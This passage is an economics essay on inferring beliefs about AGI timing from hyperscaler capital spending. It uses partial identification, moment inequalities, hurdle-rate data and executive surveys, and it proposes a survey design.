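To infer an AGI date from capex, an analyst must first infer the probability of large revenue from the purchase. This requires a state weight, a decision rule, and assumptions about constraints and rivals. She must then know how likely large revenue is with and without AGI, by what date AGI would have to arrive to pay for the purchase, and how the yearly chance of AGI arriving changes after that date.

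Anyone inferring an AGI date from expected revenue also has to define AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Revenue depends on how much work employers hand over to AI, so a date inferred from it need not match either one.

No published inference meets all these requirements:

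| What a date needs | Cahn | LessWrong post | Wachter and Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | None given | "Probably" | 50% a year for two years, assumed |
| Chance that ordinary AI pays | Zero | Zero, unless governments ban free models | Not separated from AGI |
| Deadline | None | End of 2029 | 2030, assumed |
| Yearly chance after the deadline | None | None | 4%, from share prices |

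Cahn proposes a market-implied probability rather than a date, so the missing deadline matters less for his argument. The LessWrong post does give a deadline. It says hyperscalers are betting that the productivity gains will arrive within four years, by the end of 2029. But its $2.45 trillion spending figure includes purchases planned for 2027. With a four-year life, chips bought at the end of 2027 would still be earning revenue in late 2031, so the spending does not require the gains to come by 2029.

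Wachter and Wachter chose 2028 and 2029 as the years of even odds partly because forecasts exist for that period, and they acknowledge that their broad conclusions don't depend on the interval. Their model would fit capex from 2024 to 2027 equally well if those years were 2038 and 2039, because companies in the model do not anticipate them. Their rate of 4% a year for later years gives a median wait of 17 years for another 2.7-fold boom in productivity, which need not involve AGI.

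## Bounds instead of a single number

An analyst who cannot defend an exact state weight, or an exact loss to rivals, may still be able to defend a range for each. Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that economists should make only the assumptions they find credible, then report every answer that fits both the assumptions and the data. Economists call this approach partial identification, and they call the set of answers that fit the identified set.

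Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those say yes, which is 48% of the whole sample. The true share is then between 48%, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 68%, if they would all have said yes. Reporting 60% assumes that the people who didn't answer would have said yes at the same rate as the rest. Manski argues more generally that stronger assumptions give a narrower answer that fewer people have reason to believe.

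### Ranges for the data centre

For an investment, the procedure has four steps:

1. List everything that affects the break-even probability.
2. Give each unknown a range wide enough that a reasonable critic would accept it.
3. Calculate the break-even probability with every unknown at the value that makes it lowest, and again with every unknown at the value that makes it highest.
4. Add assumptions one at a time and recalculate, to see which of them narrows the answer most.

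In the data-centre example, let r be the return without AGI, c the loss from abstaining if AGI arrives, and w the state weight. With the odds conversion used earlier,

break-even odds = (100 − r) ÷ (w × (300 + c))

| What the analyst assumes | Lowest break-even probability | Highest break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| r = 60, c = 0, w = 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| r from 40 to 80, c = 0, w = 1 | 6.3% | 16.7% |
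| r from 40 to 80, c from 0 to 400, w = 1 | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| The same r and c, w from 1/2 to 2 | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| The same r and c, w from 1/8 to 8 | 0.4% | 61.5% |

The 0.4% comes from a return of 80 without AGI, a loss of 400 to rivals and a weight of 8, which give odds of 20/5,600. The 61.5% comes from a return of 40, no loss to rivals and a weight of 1/8, which give odds of 60/37.5. Allowing for rivals lowers only the bottom of the range, because the top assumes no loss from abstaining.

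The next table starts from the widest ranges and shows what the analyst would gain by learning one unknown exactly.

| What the analyst learns | Range of the break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% to 61.5% |
| The return without AGI is 60 | 0.7% to 51.6% |
| The loss to rivals is 0 | 0.8% to 61.5% |
| The loss to rivals is 400 | 0.4% to 40.7% |
| The state weight is 1 | 2.8% to 16.7% |

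The state weight matters most. At the widest ranges, the highest break-even odds are 448 times the lowest. The weight accounts for a factor of 64, the return without AGI for a factor of 3, and the loss to rivals for a factor of 7/3. Knowing the weight exactly would reduce the ratio from 448 to 7, whatever the weight is.

An analyst who assumes only that AGI would make the owners richer can still rule out weights above 1, which raises the bottom of the range from 0.4% to 2.8% and leaves the top at 61.5%.

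These tables leave out some unknowns. A company that chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret would buy whenever it thought AGI possible, so if the company may be using that rule, the bottom of the range falls to just above zero. The same happens if, without AGI, not buying might cost the company as much as it would lose on the data centre.

### Why an upper bound needs a refusal

A purchase gives only a lower bound on the company's belief, and these percentages are possible values of that bound. If the break-even probability could be as low as 0.4%, the analyst can conclude only that the belief is between 0.4% and 100%. Under one extreme set of assumptions, the company's belief must be at least 61.5%.

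We can infer an upper bound only from an investment that the company could have made but declined, so we can't infer one when finance or supply is the limit. Suppose the company buys the data centre in the example, then declines a second one that would return 400 with AGI and 20 without it. The second has a break-even probability of 21.1%. With a weight of 1 and no loss to rivals, the probability the company assigns to AGI must lie between 11.8% and 21.1%.

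The identified set is 6.3% to 34.8% with weights from 1/2 to 2, and 1.6% to 68.1% with weights from 1/8 to 8. The second range is still wide, but both its ends now come from the company's choices.

### Averages over many decisions

Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2011), in *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, extend this reasoning from one company's choices to many. (A moment, in statistics, is a type of average.) They assume that each company expected its choice to be at least as profitable as the alternatives, given what it knew at the time. The analyst does not have to know what information the company had. Some choices turn out better than the company expected and others worse, but over enough decisions these errors should cancel.

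They used data from 2002 on 291 banks in Massachusetts, each of which had chosen how many cash machines to install. On average, the last machine must have earned at least what it cost, and one more would have earned less than that:

revenue from the last machine ≥ cost of a machine ≥ revenue from one more machine

These averages put the cost between $24,452 and $25,283. Allowing for the small sample widened the range to between $20,544 and $29,006. Banks with no machines have no last machine to examine, and they may have none because their costs were unusually high. Correcting for this raised the upper bound of the first range by a little over $1,000.

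Inequalities can also expose a bad assumption. When Pakes and colleagues gave more weight to banks with more branches or in larger markets, no single cost satisfied every inequality, and a formal test rejected the model. The data-centre example would fail in the same way if a company bought a data centre with a break-even probability of 21.1% and freely declined one with 11.8%. No belief would explain both choices, so the analyst would have to reconsider the returns, the weight or the way the company decides.

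The averaging step is the main obstacle to using this method for AGI. One bank's overestimate could offset another's underestimate, because the banks faced different local conditions. But if AGI does not arrive by 2030, every data centre whose owner was counting on it will fall short of expectations at the same time, so a larger sample of data centres would not cancel the error.

### What exporters knew

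*What Do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) uses similar inequalities to investigate what companies knew when they made their choices. This is closer to inferring beliefs from capex than the banking study, where the unknown was a cost. The paper studies Chilean chemical and food companies deciding which countries to export to. Entering a country has a fixed cost, so a company exports there only if it expects enough revenue. The researchers could see where the companies exported but not how much revenue they expected.

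They estimated the fixed cost under three assumptions. The first was that companies foresaw their revenue perfectly. The second was that they knew only the distance to the country, Chile's total exports there in the previous year and their own domestic sales in that year. The third was that they knew at least those three facts. The table gives the results for chemicals, in thousands of dollars.

| What the companies knew | Argentina | Japan | United States |
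|---|---|---|---|
| Their future revenue | 868 | 2,621 | 1,645 |
| Only the three facts | 349 | 1,069 | 668 |
| At least the three facts | 80–103 | 309–414 | 181–240 |

The assumption about knowledge changes the estimated cost roughly tenfold. Actual revenue is a noisy measure of the revenue companies expected, so an analyst who assumes perfect foresight will think that companies respond only weakly to revenue and overestimate their costs. The second row also relies on a strong assumption, that companies knew nothing else. If that is wrong, the estimate can fall outside the range in the third row, as it does here.

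The ranges are narrow because Dickstein and Morales combined two kinds of inequality. For the part of the cost that does not depend on distance, one kind alone gave $35,000 to $129,000 and the other gave $44,000 to $133,000. Together they gave $63,000 to $81,000.

They then tested what the companies knew. If companies use a fact in their forecasts, their forecast errors should be unrelated to it, which gives further inequalities. The tests rejected perfect foresight in both industries but did not reject the idea that companies knew at least the three facts.

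Large companies, meaning those with above-median domestic sales, also seemed to know how favourable each foreign market had been in the previous year, even if they had not exported there that year. The tests mostly rejected this for small companies. Failing to reject it for large companies is weaker than confirming it, but the contrast with small companies is informative.

By analogy, hyperscalers probably know a lot about current demand for computing. The test cannot show whether they know anything about AGI, because it compares companies' choices with the revenue that later became available. No company has yet earned revenue in a world that everyone agrees has AGI.

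### Beliefs close to a benchmark

An analyst can also bound beliefs directly. As Borovička and colleagues explain, to recover beliefs from prices, an analyst must restrict either the value of money in each outcome or the beliefs themselves. Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020) restrict both in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*. They fix investors' risk aversion at 1 and allow only beliefs within a certain distance of a benchmark, the historical frequency of events.

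They measure the distance with relative entropy. For an event with two outcomes, a belief p and a benchmark q, it is

distance = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The distance is zero if the belief equals the benchmark, and it grows as the two move apart. Chen and colleagues first find the smallest distance at which some belief can explain the prices. They then allow a slightly larger distance and report the highest and lowest expectations that fit the prices.

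Their example uses American share and Treasury bill returns from 1954 to 2016. With risk aversion this low, the historical frequencies could not explain the prices, so investors must have been more pessimistic than history warranted. In the data, dividends were high relative to share prices 27% of the time, and high returns tended to follow. Under the beliefs that fit the prices and are closest to the historical frequencies, dividends are high relative to share prices only 4% of the time.

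The minimum distance was 0.0284 per quarter. This means that if the historical frequencies were correct, the chance of wrongly rejecting them in favour of the pessimistic beliefs would halve with about every six years of new data, so investors could hold such beliefs for a long time without clear evidence against them. Chen and colleagues allowed 20% more than the minimum, which they call a bit arbitrary, and they say that deciding when a distance is implausible remains "a judgment call".

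For AGI, an analyst might use a survey of forecasters to set a benchmark of 20%. A maximum distance of 0.05 would then allow beliefs from about 8.5% to 33.5%. If the company also bought the data centre with a break-even probability of 11.8%, the identified set would be 11.8% to 33.5%. The purchase supplies only the lower end of that range, while the upper end comes from the benchmark and the chosen distance. With a maximum distance of 0.2, the benchmark would allow beliefs from about 0.5% to 48%.

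For share prices, analysts can use decades of returns to interpret the distance. There is no such record for AGI, so an analyst would have little basis for choosing 0.05 over 0.2.

### Expectations from repeated choices

An, Hu and Xiao (2018) prove in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* that an analyst can recover exact beliefs and preferences together from people's repeated choices, without assuming that the beliefs are accurate. Their theorem is compatible with the proof that many combinations of belief and utility fit the same choices, because it adds assumptions which that proof did not make.

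The analyst must know the distribution of the random influences on people's choices and how much people discount the future. The beliefs must stay the same over time, and the analyst must already know them for at least one combination of situation and action. The method relies heavily on the assumption that the random influences have the same distribution in every situation, which provides a common unit for measuring value across situations. Otherwise, a state weight would have to provide that unit.

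Someone deciding whether to work considers how working now will affect her later income. That effect matters less as she nears the end of her career. Her beliefs and her taste for work stay the same, so researchers can identify what she expects from how her choices change as the time remaining shrinks.

An and colleagues applied the method to data on women's decisions about work from a long-running American household survey. Women in low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising. With accurate expectations, women with low and medium incomes would have been more likely to work, and women with high incomes less likely.

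Hyperscalers make repeated choices too, but the method requires observing choices in every situation that the beliefs concern, and no one has observed a company investing both before and after AGI. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, but beliefs about AI change with each major model release.

### Whether wide bounds are useful

One objection is that a range of 0.4% to 100% is uninformative because it excludes almost nothing. Investors and governments have to act, and a single estimate may help them more, even if its assumptions are doubtful. In an earlier version of their study, Dickstein and Morales (2015) accept that bounds have to be narrow enough to inform a decision.

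Manski replies that a narrower range would not be based on more evidence. If the extra precision comes from assuming a state weight of 1, readers should know that, because those who reject the assumption have no reason to accept the estimate.

Wide bounds can also settle some arguments. Suppose someone claims that buying the data centre proves the company thinks AGI more likely than not. The break-even probability reaches 50% only if

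w ≤ (100 − r) ÷ (300 + c)

With the ranges above, the right-hand side is at most 60/300, or 1/5. Anyone who makes the claim must therefore argue that a dollar after AGI would be worth no more than a fifth as much to the owners as a dollar without it. Critics can examine that specific assumption about the owners' wealth. Sensitivity analysis, which Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes as a complementary approach, also works back from a conclusion to the assumptions under which it holds.

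A narrow range can also be wrong. In the 2015 version of their study, Dickstein and Morales put the fixed cost of exporting chemicals to Argentina between about $270,000 and $298,000. In 2018, after they changed how they modelled revenue, the range was $79,500 to $102,600. The two ranges do not overlap. Both allowed for uncertainty about what the companies knew, but not about the rest of the model. The ranges for the data centre likewise depend on the return of 400 with AGI, which every row assumes.

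An analyst could instead assign a probability to each combination of unknowns and report the average as a single number. But if the choices fit every weight equally well, she can never use them to check the probabilities she assigned to the weights.

### Records of approved and rejected projects

Companies announce the projects they build but seldom disclose the ones they turn down, so records of these refusals are the most valuable missing data. The analyst would need the reason for each refusal, the returns the company forecast with and without AGI, and what it expected to lose by not investing.

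An approval reveals more about the company's belief when the data centre would return little without AGI, while a refusal reveals more when it would return a lot without AGI. For example, if the company freely declined a data centre that would return 90 without AGI and 400 with it, its belief could be no higher than 3.2% at a weight of 1. The analyst should therefore look for approved projects that depend heavily on AGI and rejected projects that hardly depend on it.

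The best evidence would be two similar projects, one approved and one rejected. Suppose the company approved a data centre that would return 60 without AGI and rejected one that would return 55, with everything else the same and enough money, chips and power for both. At a weight of 1, its belief must lie between 11.8% and 13.0%.

With weights from 1/8 to 8, the same two decisions are consistent with any probability of AGI from 1.6% to 54.5%. More project files would not narrow this range much, because the same weight applies to every project that pays off if AGI arrives. To learn the weight, the analyst would have to find out who owns the company, how AGI would change the owners' wealth and what they would do with another dollar.

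## Combining stated expectations with observed choices

We can also learn what executives believe about AGI by asking them. Economists long distrusted such answers. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, recalls the old teaching that a good economist "believes what people do, not what they say". He thinks this rule fails when people choose without knowing the outcome, because their choices then depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences.

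### The ultimatum game

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. One player proposes how to split a sum, say $100. The other player accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. Many proposers offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people like fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half if she expected the other player to reject a smaller offer.

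Manski considers two kinds of proposer. The selfish one cares only about her own money, while the fair-minded one tries to maximise the product of the two players' money. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept a given offer. The table identifies each belief by its probability that an offer of $25 is accepted.

| Believed chance that the other player accepts $25 | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
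|---|---|---|
| 75% | $25 | $50 |
| 33% | $50 | $50 |
| 25% | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50, so the offer alone does not show which kind of proposer made it. Suppose the experimenter also asks how likely the other player is to accept $25. A proposer who offers $50 and answers 75% must be fair-minded, and one who offers $50 and answers 25% must be selfish. If the proposer answers 33%, the experimenter still cannot tell.

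Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people know the true odds. Manski finds this implausible in most settings. Labour economists disagree about how much education raises earnings, for example, so teenagers deciding whether to study are unlikely to know. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the assumption by comparing people to an expert pool player, who can predict where a ball will go without knowing physics. Manski replies that a pool player has practised in conditions that stay the same. His reply also applies to AI investment, because no executive has practised investing in the run-up to AGI.

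He recommends asking for probabilities instead of words. People mean different things by "very likely", and a choice of three or four phrases hides how unsure they are. People who have no single probability in mind can give a range.

### What one statement adds to one purchase

Once the analyst has measured the belief, she can use the purchase to learn something else. Rearranging the earlier conversion gives

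state weight = risk-neutral odds ÷ odds of the stated belief

Suppose an executive gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in time, and the last data centre her company chose to build is the one in the example, with a break-even probability of 11.8%. Dividing the risk-neutral odds of 2/15 by her stated odds of 1 gives a state weight of 2/15, or about 0.13. This is not absurd, because with risk aversion of 3 we would expect such a weight if AGI roughly doubled the owners' consumption.

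But the company may have stopped building because it ran out of money, or the executive may not have meant what she said. Let s be the gain that the company expects from another 100 of finance, measured in dollars without AGI. For the last data centre it builds,

belief × weight × 300 = (1 − belief) × 40 + s

The executive's statement and the company's purchase fit all of these explanations:

| Explanation | True belief | State weight | Expected gain from another 100 of finance (s) |
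|---|---|---|---|
| The owners would value money less after AGI | 50% | 0.13 | 0 |
| The company ran out of money | 50% | 1 | 130 |
| The executive exaggerated | 11.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Some of each | 30% | 0.5 | 17 |

Another possible explanation is that the company judges every plan by its worst case. Its estimates could range from 11.8% to 88.2%, and the executive could have reported the midpoint, 50%. She may also have rounded. If 50% stood for anything from 40% to 60%, the weight in the first row could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.09.

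A second statement helps a little. Suppose the executive raises her probability to 67% after a new model comes out, which doubles the odds. If her company has enough money and its weight has not changed, it should now accept risk-neutral odds of up to 4/15, which would include the data centre that returns 400 with AGI and 20 without it. If the company still builds no more than before, a limit on finance or supply becomes a more likely explanation. But an executive who always multiplied her true odds by 7.5 would also pass this test, so the test cannot distinguish a low weight from habitual exaggeration.

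### How well stated beliefs predict choices

*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) tested whether executives' stated expectations are related to what their companies do. It used a quarterly Duke University survey in which American finance chiefs forecast their companies' earnings and capital spending for the next 12 months. In 56 quarters of averages across companies, each extra percentage point of expected earnings growth was associated with 0.6 points more planned investment growth. In 1,133 observations of individual companies from 2005 to 2012, the figure was 0.4 points. In both sets of data, each extra point of expected earnings growth was also associated with 0.6 points more actual investment growth over the following year.

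These links held when Gennaioli and colleagues controlled for Tobin's Q, discount rates and economic uncertainty. Recent cash flow had no clear effect on investment plans once they controlled for expectations. This supports the critics of the older cash-flow studies.

Private investors act on their beliefs much more weakly than a standard model predicts. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) matched 46,419 survey responses from clients of the fund manager Vanguard with the clients' holdings there, which averaged more than half a million dollars. Clients who expected shares to return 1 percentage point more over the next year held only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. The standard model, in which investors can trade freely, predicts a response about ten times as large.

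An analyst who used that standard model to infer beliefs from portfolios would greatly underestimate changes in expected returns. If a client raised her equity share by 7 percentage points, the analyst would infer that her expected return had risen by about 1 point, while the average response in the survey would imply a rise of 10 points. Giglio and colleagues estimate that clients who paid attention, traded often, felt confident and held tax-advantaged accounts responded about three times as strongly as the average client. Hyperscalers are probably more like these clients than the average one, since they have large finance departments and revise their plans every quarter.

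Ma, Ropele and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, also found a weak response among companies. They used a Bank of Italy survey with about 37,000 yearly observations from 2002 to 2017. When a company raised its sales forecast by 10%, its capital rose by about 4%, whereas a simple model without adjustment costs predicts 10%.

This gap is ambiguous in the same way as the executive's 50%. Companies may respond slowly because changing their capital is costly, or the forecasts that managers report may differ from the ones they use. Ma and colleagues separated the two explanations by also looking at how smoothly companies invested and how far their forecasts missed actual sales. They concluded that both explanations contributed to the gap. An analyst of AGI cannot measure forecast errors in this way because she has no outcomes to compare with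 the forecasts.

The managers also made persistent mistakes. A company whose sales beat its forecast by 10% one year typically beat the next year's forecast by about 3%. Ma and colleagues infer that managers gave new information less than half the weight it deserved. The average manager invested 10% less than a fully rational one would have after fairly good news about productivity, and 17% more after fairly bad news. Gennaioli and colleagues found signs that the American finance chiefs expected recent trends to continue, which seems to be the opposite mistake. Analysts therefore can't apply one standard correction to executives' forecasts.

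All three studies concern ordinary sales, profits and share returns over about a year, so they are weaker evidence of how well stated beliefs about AGI would predict choices.

### Measured hurdle rates

Executives can also state the return they require, which the analyst would otherwise have to assume. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, searched transcripts of earnings calls and similar events from 2002 to 2021 for such figures. They and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs. In one of these, from 2014, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% and said it required a 15% return on investments.

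They collected 2,728 of these required returns, or hurdle rates, from 1,284 companies. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while the companies put their cost of capital at 8.4% on average. Part of the gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and set a higher hurdle to make up for it. Among those that clearly counted all such costs, the average hurdle was 11.5%, still about 3 points above the cost of capital.

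The choice of rate matters a great deal for the data centre that pays 487 with AGI or 73 without it after five years. The table's last column uses the executive's stated belief of 50%.

| Discount rate | Break-even probability | State weight implied by a 50% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (safe rate) | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| 8.4% (average perceived cost of capital) | 18.5% | 0.23 |
| 11.5% (average hurdle, all costs counted) | 24.0% | 0.32 |
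| 15.7% (average reported hurdle) | 32.4% | 0.48 |

A high hurdle rate can therefore explain much of what looked like a low value of money after AGI. But the two may overlap, since a company may have raised its hurdle rate because its owners dislike the risk that AGI does not arrive.

Hurdle rates also respond slowly to financial markets. A change in a company's cost of capital had no effect on its hurdle rate within two years, and after three or four years the hurdle rate had moved by only a quarter as much. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) reports that the gap between the two rates in the United States widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. The reported hurdle rates seem to guide decisions, since when a company's gap widened by 1 percentage point, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower.

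This slowness supports Wachter and Wachter's assumption that the return companies require has not fallen since 2022, which underlies their estimate of a 2.7-fold rise in productivity. The 15% return they use is close to the average reported hurdle rate, but it looks high if the analyst counts running costs separately. With a required return of 11.5%, the LessWrong post's requirement of $667 billion a year would fall to about $610 billion.

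Gormsen and Huber (2024), in *Firms' Perceived Cost of Capital*, found that expected returns calculated from market prices explain little of the variation in companies' own estimates of their cost of capital, while a measure of underlying business risk explains about half. An analyst who took the required return from share prices could therefore be using a number that the company never used.

The data end in September 2021, before the AI boom, and only about 1% of the calls contained a hurdle rate. A hyperscaler may also apply a different standard to AI than to its other projects. Shareholders could ask whether it does on the next earnings call, and the answer would be more useful than further comments on the size of the opportunity.

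### What executives say about AGI

The best-known statements come from interviews, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes several. Sam Altman thought that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidency, and Dario Amodei gave a date of 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building its own data centres, was "100%" sure that an AI system would be more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030.

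Only Musk gave a number, 100%, but the formula doesn't work at 100% because the odds are infinite. If he turned down even one data centre that depended on AGI, the implied state weight would be zero. Such a refusal could be due to a shortage of money or chips, or it could mean that he had exaggerated his confidence. Altman's "probably" means more than 50%, but he did not say how much more.

Most experts expect AGI later than these executives do. The executives may still be sincere, because they may have seen results that outsiders have not. But they also benefit from predicting early dates. A laboratory that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit researchers more easily, and a chip maker whose customers expect AGI will sell more chips.

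Hyperscaler leaders may have the opposite incentive. Their shareholders worry about overspending, and capex is easier to justify with current demand than with a technology that may not arrive. Amazon's and Alphabet's silence about superintelligence on their October earnings calls is therefore weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

| Statement | Main audience | What the speaker may gain | Cost of being wrong or insincere |
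|---|---|---|---|
| AGI date in an interview | Investors, recruits and governments | Money, staff and influence | Some embarrassment, perhaps years later |
| Forecast on an earnings call | Shareholders and analysts | Support for the spending plan | Hard questions next quarter, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Warning in a securities filing | Shareholders and courts | Protection from lawsuits | Small, if the warning turns out to be unnecessary |
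| Answer to a business survey | The firm that runs the survey | Little | Almost none |

Legal liability makes some statements more reliable than others. Gormsen and Huber point out that lawyers use earnings calls as evidence in securities cases, and that analysts can compare a hurdle rate with the company's later investments. Nobody can check a belief about AGI this way. American law also protects companies' forecasts if they come with adequate warnings, so an executive who thinks AGI has a 20% chance and one who thinks it has an 80% chance could sign the same cautious paragraph.

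Few of the thousands of companies that file with the American securities regulator mention AGI in their filings. According to The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), only 29 had done so since 2023. A growing count would show that lawyers and managers take the subject more seriously, but not how likely they think AGI is, since a company may mention it as a goal, a risk or a rival's claim without giving a probability.

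Business surveys ask many more executives, but about different things:

- Gartner's *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) counts chief executives who expect a "high to medium degree of change".
- In KPMG's *2026 CEO Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), 77% of American chief executives agreed that generative AI may have been overhyped over the past year but that people probably underrate its effect over the next five to ten.
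- A later KPMG survey found that nearly four in five chief executives consider AI a top investment priority for the next three years, as Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports.

An executive could give all three answers whether she put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1% or 90%. The KPMG statement about hype also combines two opinions, so someone who held only one would have no good answer. Most respondents run companies that buy AI rather than build data centres, and Gartner and KPMG both sell advice on the subject.

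Some of the answers are better evidence of motives than of beliefs. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), half of 640 chief executives said that their job stability depended on getting AI strategy right. Such an executive may spend on AI and praise it to protect herself. According to TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*, the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives in late 2025 and found that 68% planned to raise AI spending in 2026, even though fewer than half of current projects had paid off. These executives may have expected better returns later or been afraid to stop.

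### A survey that would help

A more useful survey would ask the people who approve data centres for numbers that an analyst could combine with their companies' spending. The table shows the main questions, with example answers from an imaginary executive.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is AGI, by a definition printed in the survey, by the end of 2030? | 50%, or a range of 40% to 60% |
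| How likely is large AI revenue, above a stated amount, if AGI arrives by then? | 70% |
| How likely is it if AGI does not? | 10% |
| What would your company spend next year if you knew that AGI would arrive by then, with no shortage of finance, chips or power? | $260 billion |
| What would it spend if you knew that AGI would not? | $60 billion |
| What does it plan to spend? | $100 billion |
| What would it plan to spend, without knowing about AGI, if finance, chips and power were plentiful at today's prices? | $160 billion |

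The first three answers imply a 40% chance of large revenue (half of 70% plus half of 10%). The interviewer can also ask for that probability directly. A very different answer would show that the executive had not thought the first three through.

The spending answers let the analyst estimate a risk-neutral probability without knowing what a data centre would return. If the value of extra capacity falls at the same rate with AGI as without it, the best plan is an average of the two extreme plans, weighted by their risk-neutral probabilities. So

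risk-neutral probability = (planned spending − spending without AGI) ÷ (spending with AGI − spending without AGI)

Using the actual plan of $100 billion gives 40/200, or 20%. The odds are 1/4, so a stated belief of 50% would imply a state weight of 1/4. But this company wanted to spend $160 billion and could not. Using that figure gives 100/200, or 50%, and the implied weight is 1. Without the last question in the table, we would have concluded that the owners care little about money after AGI, rather than that the company could not get everything it wanted. If the executive's belief is anywhere in her range of 40% to 60%, the weight lies between 0.67 and 1.5.

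Almost any manager would say she could use more money, so the survey should also ask her to describe the best project that more finance would have allowed, including its cost, its expected returns with and without AGI, and why it was not chosen. Separate questions about chips and electricity would show which shortage limited investment. If she could not name a project, the analyst should doubt that it was finance.

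Exaggeration is harder to detect. Suppose the company had no shortages and planned to spend $100 billion in either case. The analyst could not tell whether the weight was 1/4 or the executive's true belief was 20%. Asking the main shareholders to compare sums of money with and without AGI, at stated odds, would give a separate estimate of the weight. The interviewer could also ask for forecasts of next year's revenue and capex, and trust people less if their forecasts were consistently too optimistic. This is only a partial check, because someone can forecast revenue honestly and still exaggerate about AGI.

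Manski (2017) also urges researchers to measure how people revise their expectations after a surprise. Repeating the AGI survey after each major model release would show whether executives' probabilities changed, and whether their spending plans changed with them.

Some respondents would struggle with the questions. Ma and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American plant managers could not form and express a probability distribution. Giglio and colleagues made the task easier by asking clients to divide 100% among five ranges of returns and showing the result in an on-screen chart. The same format would work for AGI dates, with "after 2050 or never" as the last choice.

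The Duke and Bank of Italy surveys show that companies will answer regular questions about their plans, and that researchers can match the answers with company accounts. Hyperscalers would be harder to persuade to take part. There are only five of them, so a published average would reveal a good deal about each one, and their lawyers might not want a record that a director gave AGI a 5% chance in the month the board approved $100 billion of data centres. A trusted institution such as a central bank could keep the answers confidential and publish them several years later. The delay would make the survey less useful to investors, but it would also give executives less reason to say what investors wanted to hear.
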